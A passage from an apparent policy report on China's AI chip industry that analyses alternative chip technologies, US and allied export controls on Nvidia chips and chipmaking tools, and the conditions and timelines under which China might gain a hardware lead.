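1. One circuit quickly finds a rough solution.
2. A second, more precise set of circuits multiplies that solution by the matrix to see how far off it is.
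3. The first circuit solves for the error, and the chip subtracts the result.
4. The chip repeats this until the error is small enough.

Using cells that store only three bits each, the team reached 24-bit precision. It solved problems with 16 by 16 matrices and showed that the method can separate signals in wireless networks. The team calculated that larger versions of the chips could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors at the same precision. It did not measure these gains on the small chips.

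A 16 by 16 matrix has 256 entries, while a single matrix in a language model often has tens of millions. A model with 80 billion 8-bit parameters would need about 240 billion three-bit cells. The columns need converters to turn currents back into digital numbers, and these can take up more space and use more energy than the memory cells. Language models mainly need multiplication, so a fast equation solver is more immediately useful for communications and scientific computing.

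### New transistor materials

Silicon transistors leak more current as they shrink, because the gate loses control over the channel it is supposed to switch off. Molybdenum disulfide forms sheets three atoms thick, and the gate can control such a thin channel much better. Carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometer wide, offer similar control and carry current very well.

Researchers at Fudan University built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors and described it in Nature in April 2025. It can run standard instructions, but it works at only about 1,000 cycles a second and handles one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers takes 32 cycles. By comparison, a 400 mm² die on SMIC's N+3 process has room for about 45 billion transistors that switch billions of times a second.

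Peking University made a small AI processor from 3,000 carbon nanotube transistors in 2024. It recognized handwritten digits with up to 88 percent accuracy. To make a larger processor, a factory has to remove nearly all the nanotubes that behave like metals instead of semiconductors, and line up the rest, evenly spaced, across a whole wafer.

A dense chip made from either material would still need good lithography to make fine patterns for its gates and wires. The laboratory chips avoid it only because their transistors are very large. The materials might help China more in stacked chips. Some can be placed on top of finished silicon at temperatures that do not damage the circuits below, which would add a layer of transistors without bonding a second wafer.

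### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Each artificial neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a brief pulse, or spike, once the total passes a threshold. Neurons that receive no spikes use hardly any energy, so the chips are very efficient when little is happening, for example in a camera watching an empty street. Neuromorphic chips do not require an advanced manufacturing process, and Tsinghua University's 2019 Tianjic chip, which steered a bicycle, used 28 nm technology.

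Zhejiang University announced a much larger system called Darwin Monkey in August 2025. It has 960 chips with over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion connections, and draws about 2,000 watts. The university says the system can run a DeepSeek model and simulate animal brains, but did not show that it does so faster or more cheaply than ordinary AI chips.

A chip's neuron count is a poor measure of how useful it is for AI. Spiking chips save energy when neurons are idle, but few neurons would be idle when running today's leading models, which rely on large matrix multiplications where most of the numbers matter. Developers would have to find spiking models that perform as well as these and then train them, and they currently train spiking models on ordinary AI chips.

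### Does China lead in this research?

China publishes more chip research than any other country. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, found in 2025 that Chinese institutions contributed to about a third of the world's papers on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023, and to half of the most cited ones. The American shares were about 15 and 22 percent. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia keep much of their best work secret, so these counts reflect university research better than industry research.

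The individual technologies give a more mixed picture:

| Technology | Chinese demonstration | Foreign counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Optical chips | Shanghai Jiao Tong, 2025: image generation | Lightmatter, 2025: standard image and language models |
| In-memory computing | Peking University, 2025: equations at 24-bit precision | IBM, 2023: image recognition on a 64-core chip |
| Two-dimensional materials | Fudan, 2025: 5,900 transistors, about 1 kHz | Penn State, 2025: about 2,000 transistors, up to 25 kHz |
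| Carbon nanotubes | Peking University, 2024: 3,000 transistors | MIT, 2019: over 14,000 transistors |
| Brain-inspired chips | Zhejiang, 2025: over 2 billion neurons | Intel, 2024: 1.15 billion neurons |

China is among the leaders in all five and arguably ahead in some, such as high-precision analog computing. It has no large lead in any of them, and the published papers give foreign competitors a good starting point.

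Export controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to put such chips into production, because they can't buy better conventional ones. Being first to manufacture them could bring an advantage that publishing research does not, since much of the skill in making a new device comes from running a production line. But if a technology works on a 28 nm process in China, an American designer can order something similar from TSMC and pair it with more advanced digital circuits and memory.

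## Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

Export controls have probably slowed China's production of AI chips a great deal so far. They have also brought Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. The size of both effects is uncertain because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

### What the controls block

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which technology exports need a license and claims authority over many goods made abroad. Under its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), a foreign machine can need an American license if it contains a chip nobody could make without American technology. BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese exporters from this rule because their governments have their own controls.

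Exporting advanced AI chips to China has required a license since October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adjusted the performance limits and extended the requirement to other countries through which chips could reach China. Foundries must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. BIS introduced this presumption after Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through Sophgo, and in November 2026 it narrowed the grounds for setting the presumption aside.

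The December 2024 rule restricted HBM, 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. It also covers the digital keys that renew licenses for restricted software already in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, some tool restrictions apply only to advanced factories, which BIS defines as those making logic chips below the 16/14 nm generation, DRAM below 18 nm, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

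The Netherlands has required export licenses for ASML's newer immersion scanners since September 2023 and for two older models since September 2024. Japan has required them for 23 types of chipmaking tools since July 2023. Both countries' rules are looser than the American ones, especially on servicing. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, notes that China has imported hundreds of immersion scanners and that they need constant servicing from ASML.

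### The decisions on Nvidia's H20 and H200

American policy on selling weaker Nvidia chips to China has changed several times. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200.

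BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. BIS now reviews applications case by case, where it used to presume denial, for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

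- Huawei Ascend 950DT: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000
- Nvidia H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- Nvidia B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

The limit allows exports of a chip twice as fast as Huawei's best but excludes Nvidia's newer generations. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Exporters must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips. They can send China at most half as many units of a product as they ship to American users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff.

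China then imposed its own restrictions on purchases. In July 2026, the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, China was approving imports case by case. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of that allowance outside mainland China. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for Chinese companies' operations in third countries. On paper, the two governments' rules together leave companies few places besides Hong Kong and Macau to put those chips.

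Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, in the third quarter of 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If all of those chips were H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 of them. Together they would have more than a third of the computing power of the chips Huawei produces in an average quarter of 2026.

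A new American rule on rented chips may matter more than the H200 decisions, because renting abroad gives Chinese companies about a million H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's count. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that Chinese-owned companies outside China already needed a license to buy advanced chips. But a foreign data center could buy the chips and rent them to those companies. Since November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

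That threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips would take more than six years to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Data centers already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Smaller rentals remain legal, and an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for users, may help companies such as ByteDance. BIS also extended the license requirement for chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded American-owned buyers.

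### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would close the gap between American and allied controls on tools. Members of the House of Representatives introduced it on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The original bill would ban the sale and servicing of tools that China cannot make itself, such as immersion scanners. It would also bar foreign tools from every facility that CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC runs. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which the United States would apply its own controls to foreign machines that use American technology, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor.

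Tom's Hardware reported that a later version eased the limits on etching tools that work at very low temperatures but kept the ban on immersion scanners. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes an even softer version. Chris McGuire, who has argued for strict controls, said this version would still stop exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The article does not list the tools, so it is unclear how much of the immersion ban survives. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require companies to track their chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

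If the MATCH Act passes, the controls will be much harder to reverse. BIS can rewrite its own rules, as it did for the H200, but no future administration could undo the act alone, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. The Dutch government opposes the bill and insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies export. Its trade minister planned to lobby against the bill in Washington that same week, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

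### The case that controls work

The evidence that export controls slow China down is clearest for EUV lithography. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine before the Dutch government withheld ASML's export license in 2019, so China would almost certainly have had EUV machines without the controls. SMIC has to rely on multipatterning instead, which lowers its yield and slows its production.

HBM is almost as clear a case. Samsung shipped millions of stacks to China in the last weeks before the ban took full effect, which suggests it would have kept selling without the ban. China also asked for relief from the HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks, and it is unlikely to have used its bargaining power against a restriction that helps its industry. In 2026, memory supply limits Huawei to producing about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

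However, that percentage overstates what the controls have achieved, because Nvidia is also far ahead of competitors that face no such controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia, but not enough to affect its dominance much. Even with full access to TSMC and Korean memory, Huawei would probably make fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The memory shortage may also ease as CXMT's yields improve.

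### The case that they backfire

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to improve. The best example is lithography, where SMEE sold little beyond simple scanners in two decades because factories could buy better ones from ASML. Yuliangsheng had an immersion scanner under test at SMIC within about three years of its founding. ASML calls the MATCH Act a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), though ASML has a large business in China to protect.

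The counterargument is that demand is not enough when toolmakers can't get the parts they need. The American restrictions of December 2024 also cover components and add Chinese toolmakers to a trade blacklist. Delays in getting Japanese parts have already held back production of Chinese immersion scanners. China's domestic sourcing rule mostly creates demand for tools that make older chips.

Another argument is that lost sales leave foreign companies with less money for research. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 33 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026, and the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But China's share can also fall because sales elsewhere are growing. ASML plans to increase its capacity for immersion scanners by 30 percent in 2027, so it evidently expects enough buyers.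 Losing Chinese sales would hurt more if the AI boom ended and other customers cut their orders.

Critics also point to past controls that failed to stop a technology from spreading. In 2015, the United States blocked Intel from supplying processors for China's largest supercomputers. A year later, China's Sunway TaihuLight became the world's fastest supercomputer, using Chinese processors. But an earlier generation of those processors had already powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, so the ban can't have started the project. The Soviet chip industry, by contrast, stayed years behind under export controls, even though its engineers copied Western chips for decades. Central planning was probably as much to blame as the controls.

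Spread can also be slow without any controls, as Nikon's and Canon's failed EUV projects show.

### What would China have done anyway?

China's drive for self-reliance began long before the controls. BIS says Chinese leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. That claim helps justify BIS's own rules, but the record supports it. The Big Fund and Made in China 2025 are both older than the controls. The fund's second phase was almost 50 percent larger than the first. It began in 2019, after the first American sanctions on Huawei that year but three years before the broad controls of 2022.

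China is behind the schedule it set before the controls, in the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025. It was late with immersion scanners and will probably miss the 2030 goal for EUV machines by years. These delays are hard to reconcile with the controls having sped China up a lot. But this is a rough test, because the roadmap may always have been unrealistic. In that case, China could be behind the roadmap and still be ahead of where it would have been without the controls.

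The controls probably changed Chinese factories' behavior more than the government's. Officials already wanted factories to use Chinese tools, but SMIC preferred American ones. A government order could have forced SMIC to switch, but engineers are more likely to help fix a bad machine when they can't replace it with a good one.

The H200 decisions show that lifting a control does not restore the old market. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". But when the United States offered the H200, China rationed it. Repeated changes in American policy have made this reaction more likely, because a Chinese company that builds its data centers around Nvidia chips could lose its supply at any time.

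### Why the type of control matters

An export of chips adds to China's computing power once, while a machine that makes chips adds to it every year.

| Export to China | What China gains | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Nvidia H200s | 100,000 H100-equivalents | A few years, until the chips are outdated |
| 1 million HBM stacks | Memory for 250,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 130,000 H100-equivalents | A few years |
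| One immersion scanner | Logic dies for 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents every year | A decade or more |
| Parts and servicing | Continued output from scanners that China already has | As long as the supply continues |

The scanner row assumes 1,300 to 2,000 wafers a month, all for the Ascend 950, and 25 working chips from each wafer. It also assumes that the factory has every other tool it needs and that Huawei has enough memory. Huawei does not have enough memory in 2026, so another scanner at SMIC would add few finished AI chips right away. It would add many more once CXMT makes enough HBM.

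Selling chips to China could weaken Huawei by taking away its customers. For now this effect is probably small, because demand in China exceeds what Huawei can make, and most H200s would add to Chinese chips instead of replacing them. This argument for selling chips becomes stronger if Huawei's output catches up with demand.

Selling tools weakens Chinese toolmakers more directly, since SMIC has less reason to help improve a Chinese scanner while it can buy one from ASML. But it also gives China the chipmaking capacity that the chip controls are meant to deny. The aims of weakening Chinese toolmakers and limiting that capacity conflict most for immersion scanners, because China needs them for 7 nm chips and is just beginning to make its own.

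A ban on parts and servicing can shrink the capacity China already has. If SMIC's scanners were available for half as many hours, their output would halve. Thirty scanners would then process about 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, instead of 39,000 to 60,000. That would still be several times the roughly 5,000 a month needed for Huawei's AI chips in 2026. The ban might therefore limit AI chip production more by reducing CXMT's output of memory, which is scarcer. It would also push Chinese companies to make the parts themselves, as Naura did when Lam Research could no longer service its machines.

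### Evasion

Chips are much easier to smuggle than scanners, because a suitcase can hold many chips, while an immersion scanner fills a room and needs its manufacturer's engineers. American prosecutors have documented several cases of chip smuggling. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, a tiny share of the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought to China.

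Export controls can also fail to stop software sales. In July 2025, the design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling its products to a Chinese military university through a front.

American officials are still investigating whether Megaspeed, a data center company with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, diverted some of them to China. Members of Congress are also examining whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

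Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the controls rely on abilities they do not provide, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale and detecting shipments through third countries. Chips that measure their own use could help, but developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take another four years. By then, China may depend less on foreign chips.

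### China's countermeasures

China's strongest countermeasure is its control of critical minerals. In December 2024, one day after the United States announced its restrictions on HBM and tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in car motors and industrial machines. Some carmakers had to pause production within weeks.

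These measures have already led Washington to relax some controls. In May 2025, the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal that included rare-earth shipments. In late September, it extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded in October with rare-earth rules that also covered foreign goods and required case-by-case approval for some uses in advanced chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their new rules for a year.

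China's mineral controls can backfire in the same way as American chip controls, because they give foreign mines and magnet factories customers who once preferred cheaper Chinese supplies. Building a mine or a refinery takes years, but it is much better understood than building an EUV machine. China's leverage from rare earths may therefore fade sooner than ASML's monopoly.

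## Under what conditions could China gain a hardware lead?

China could gain one kind of hardware lead while staying far behind in the others:

- **The best chip.** A single package computes faster than any rival's. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the 4-bit throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950DT.
- **The most total computing power.** A country can lead in the chips it makes each year, or in the stock it has already installed.
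- **The lowest cost of useful work.** The cost of training a model or answering a request includes chips, electricity, buildings and the time that poor software wastes.
- **The most secure supply chain.** A war, an embargo or an accident abroad would interrupt this country's production least.

Huawei is relying on clusters of weaker chips rather than on having the best chip. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2025 that such clusters could reach similar computing power (Caixin Global, 2025). China could also have a safer supply than Nvidia without the best chip, if it could make 7 nm chips entirely at home. Nvidia depends on Taiwan for logic dies, South Korea for memory and the Netherlands for EUV machines.

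### How fast would China have to grow?

Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. To draw level in the nine years to 2035, it would need:

required growth = rival's growth × 25^(1/9) = rival's growth × 1.43

If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's has to grow about 3.6-fold.

The 25-fold figure compares only two companies. It leaves out Cambricon and others on China's side, and Google, AMD and others on the American side. ChinaTalk's count of the chips sold by April 2026 gives a similar ratio, with Chinese designers responsible for about one twenty-second of the world total. Doubling the gap to 50-fold would raise the yearly factor only from 1.43 to 1.54, because the calculation spreads the gap over nine years.

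The rival's growth matters much more:

| Rival's annual growth | Growth China needs to draw level in 2035 | First year China makes more, if its output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold | Never |
| 2-fold | 2.9-fold | Never |
| 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 2038 |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 2033 |
| None | 1.43-fold | 2031 |

Even Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, with 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents from Huawei, implies growth of only 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow about 2.1-fold a year until 2028. If both continued at those rates, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's would hardly change.

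Nvidia can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2035, because its output would have to rise about 3,800-fold. The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured imply that Nvidia's chips double their arithmetic per watt about every 1.6 years, which would make them about 50 times as efficient by 2035. The remaining growth would require about 75 times as much power. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that the world was adding about 30 gigawatts of AI computing that year. At 75 times that rate, the world would have to add more than 2,000 gigawatts in 2035, which is more than half of China's generating capacity.

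Patel expects additions of 50 gigawatts in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. With the same gains in efficiency, computing power would grow about 2.6-fold in 2027 and 2.1-fold in 2029. Some slowdown is therefore very likely, but to gain a lead China needs a much larger one, and its own output must keep growing in the meantime.

### Independent lithography and memory

If China could make its own lithography scanners and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities, export controls would no longer limit how many AI chips it makes. It could also build factories faster than commercial demand justifies.

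China will probably meet the memory part of this condition first. Analysts cited by Epoch AI expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030 and to raise the share it uses for HBM from 9 percent to over 30 percent. Together, those changes would give it about ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Chinese immersion scanners will probably not make 7 nm chips in volume until the first half of the 2030s, and EUV machines will take longer. China could therefore plausibly meet the whole condition in about 2032 at the earliest, with 7 nm-class chips and an older generation of HBM.

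The main difficulty is scale. One immersion scanner can supply the logic dies for enough Ascend 950s each year to equal 200,000 to 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and to match that, China would need 330 to 500 scanners used only for these dies. Patel guessed that China might build about 100 DUV scanners of all types a year by 2030. China would also need memory for nearly 200 million chips, about 130 times as many as Huawei makes in 2026. Better chips would reduce these numbers, but Nvidia's output will probably have grown too by the 2030s.

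Spending forecasts do not suggest a buildup on this scale. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on wafer fabrication equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, TrendForce reports. That is 17 percent growth a year. AI chip production can grow faster than total spending if factories improve their yields or switch from other products to AI chips, but those gains eventually run out. Nvidia's suppliers are expanding too. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories through 2030, according to Epoch AI.

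### Cheap power and fast construction

China has a clear lead in electricity. Its total generating capacity reached 4,010 gigawatts in May 2026, according to the State Council of China (2026). The table draws on three other sources: S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), Xinhua's *China's installed power capacity sees steady expansion* (2025) and, for the United States, EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

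| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in 2025 | 10,368 TWh | Less than half as much |
| Capacity added in a year | About 550 GW, to November 2025 | 53 GW in 2025; 86 GW planned for 2026 |
| Solar and wind as a share of additions | About 80% | 65% of the 2026 plans |

The additions overstate what either country can supply around the clock, because solar panels produce nothing at night. The American figures also include batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. Consumption is a better guide, and China's electricity use grew by about 490 TWh in 2025, equal to a constant 56 gigawatts. All the world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

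Chinese projects can also go from planning to operation in months, compared with years in the United States, and their electricity can cost less than half as much, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S.*. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, told Fortune (2025) after touring the country's AI industry that people there consider power for data centers a "solved problem". By contrast, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes a severe near-term supply crunch in the United States.

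Lower electricity prices would give China only a modest advantage, because AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use. A $40,000 Nvidia chip that draws 2 kilowatts uses about 17,500 kWh a year, which costs $1,400 at an assumed 8 cents per kWh. Halving the price would save $700 a year. SemiAnalysis's estimates also imply that Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's GB200 rack, so even at half the price, the electricity for each operation would cost 15 percent more.

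The bigger risk for American companies is that they cannot get enough power at any price. IEEE ComSoc cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers could be 44 gigawatts short over three years. Patel says 70 percent of new AI capacity goes to the United States, which would be about 105 gigawatts from 2026 to 2028. A 44-gigawatt shortfall would cut those additions by about 40 percent. If Nvidia's sales fell by the same share, its lead over Huawei would shrink from 25-fold to about 15-fold. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because American companies can build their own power plants or put data centers in other countries.

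China already has an advantage in electricity, but it has too few chips to make much use of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Electricity could start to give China an edge around 2030, if Chinese chips become plentiful while American companies are still waiting for power.

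### A slowdown among the leaders

Huawei could catch up with Nvidia's best chip, Rubin, if Nvidia stopped improving on it, but a pause of a year or two would not be enough. Rubin has 17.5 times the 4-bit throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950. If Huawei doubles its chips' throughput every year, it will come close to Rubin in 2030 and pass it in 2031.

Chip performance is unlikely to plateau before 2030, although one source of Nvidia's progress is running out. Much of the reported gain in recent years came from using fewer bits per number, from 16 down to 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that this can continue, and find that estimates that mix precisions show nearly twice the true rate of progress. But throughput has also grown quickly at a constant 16 bits, and TSMC plans much larger packages, which give Nvidia room for more silicon even if transistors stop shrinking. Epoch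 AI reports that between 2026 and 2028 these packages will grow from 5.5 to 14 times the largest area a scanner can print at once.

A slowdown in investment could come sooner. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and the host estimated that adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost about $5 trillion, not counting power plants and buildings. That is about 15 percent of today's American GDP. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, spending can't keep rising at its current pace into the 2030s.

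In March 2026, Patel described a scenario in which American data centers earn only middling returns and companies cut back, while China keeps building its supply chain and eventually produces more. The main evidence against this scenario is that AI companies have started to make money from their models. Patel said in August that model developers had gone from negative to very high gross margins in about a year. A collapse in demand would also hurt Chinese chipmakers, although state funding would partly protect them.

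Political limits are another possible cause. Patel mentions a ban on data centers in New York, moratoriums in Texas and a proposal in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbors' property taxes. Some AI leaders have called for slower development for safety reasons, but President Trump played down the idea and insisted that the United States keep its lead, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Xu of Huawei argued that Chinese developers cannot yet see the risks that American ones report and should build faster, according to Stan's *‘Speed up their pace’* (2026). Huawei sells the chips those developers would need, so it would profit if they followed his advice.

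### A war or blockade that stops TSMC

TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies, mostly in Taiwan. A war or blockade that stopped its factories there would cut the world's output of advanced AI chips within months. TSMC's plants in Arizona, along with Samsung and Intel, could replace only part of the lost output. Huawei would be less affected because it now relies mainly on SMIC. China could then lead in annual output even if its own production did not grow.

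China would take much longer to lead in installed computing power. Epoch AI's projections put Nvidia's sales in 2026 and 2027 alone at roughly 70 million H100-equivalents. Even if TSMC stopped production at the beginning of 2028 and Nvidia made nothing afterwards, Huawei's total since 2026 would pass 70 million only in 2032, assuming it doubled its output every year.

The scenario's weakest assumption is that the war leaves Chinese factories unaffected. SMIC depends on ASML for spare parts and servicing, and on Japan for photoresist. The United States and its allies would probably cut off both. China would also lose new Nvidia chips and might lose access to those it rents abroad. Capturing TSMC's factories would not solve the problem, because they need the same foreign suppliers and thousands of specialized engineers.

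China could blockade Taiwan in any year, and chip industry data can't show how likely that is. But a blockade is unlikely to give China a lasting hardware lead until China can run its own chip factories without foreign help, probably in the early to mid-2030s. As China nears that point, it also has less to lose from halting TSMC's production.

### Hardware or AI methods that need no leading-edge process

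China's lithography gap would matter less if optical or in-memory chips, which can use older processes, replaced today's AI chips. New AI methods could also make chips with ordinary DRAM good enough.

Patel says the leading Chinese developers, except ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity, while the American developer Anthropic will have over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Yet the Chinese developers' public models are much less far behind than those figures suggest. One reason is that even Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for the main training run of its Mythos model, because much of a developer's computing power goes to experiments and serving customers.

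Software could also become less of an obstacle. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that rapid progress in AI may weaken the protection Nvidia gets from its CUDA software (Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*). That is plausible because AI models can increasingly write the low-level programs that a new chip needs. The delivery company Meituan also says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

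A new AI method would give China an advantage only if it helps weak chips more than strong ones or if China can keep it secret, because American companies can use new methods too. New AI methods could appear at any time, but optical or in-memory chips are unlikely to replace today's AI chips on a large scale before the mid-2030s.

### Which conditions have to coincide?

China needs both lithography scanners and memory to make more AI chips, and cheap electricity adds to its computing power only if it has enough of both. Even then, Chinese output would overtake Nvidia's only if Nvidia's growth slowed sharply or a war interrupted it.

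The dates in the table are rough judgments based on the evidence above, and each is the earliest plausible date rather than the most likely one.

| Kind of lead | What has to happen | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| Most secure supply chain | Chinese scanners, spare parts, photoresist and HBM, all in volume | Early to mid-2030s, for 7 nm-class chips |
| Lowest cost of useful work | Plentiful Chinese HBM and good software; cheap power helps | Around 2030, for running models |
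| Most total computing power | Scanners and HBM in volume, enough power, and much slower growth abroad | Mid-2030s |
| Best chip | EUV machines or very good stacking, newer HBM, and a long plateau at Nvidia | Late 2030s |

China could lead on cost before it leads in other ways, because Huawei's Ascend 950DT may already match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's Rubin will probably do better than both, but China could catch up again if HBM became cheap at home while foreign memory stayed scarce.

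A secure supply chain is the only one of these leads that does not depend on a rival's setbacks. It would also make the others easier to gain, since China could keep expanding without fear of new export controls.

### Why does timing matter?

If AI brings decisive economic or military advantages before 2030, the chips that already exist will matter most, and new Chinese factories will come too late to make much difference. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. American developers could use it to automate AI research, earn more money and buy more chips.

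Imports could change China's position faster than its own factories could. McGuire calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations that importing three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales have been far smaller.

If progress takes longer, today's chips lose their value because they become outdated within several years. Industrial capacity, including factories, engineers and power plants, then matters more. In March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, summed this up by saying that the United States wins if AI progresses quickly and China wins if it progresses slowly. Dylan Patel agreed, but added that the United States could win even if AI never matches human abilities in general, because growing revenue from today's kind of AI might be enough.

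A lead in annual output also takes time to become a lead in installed chips, and it takes longer if China's output has grown slowly. If Chinese output grew 3.6-fold a year and in 2035 matched that of a rival growing 2.5-fold a year, China would already have 83 percent as much installed computing power as the rival, because most chips in use would be new. If the rival's output had stopped growing and China had caught up by growing 1.43-fold a year, China would have only about 55 percent as much, assuming that chips last five years.

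### Who expects China to lead?

Somala and Bye of Epoch AI think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, even on its faster roadmap. Epoch AI does not rule out Huawei catching up later, but thinks it would have to stack chips better than Nvidia, greatly improve its software, gain access to a leading-edge process and expand production.

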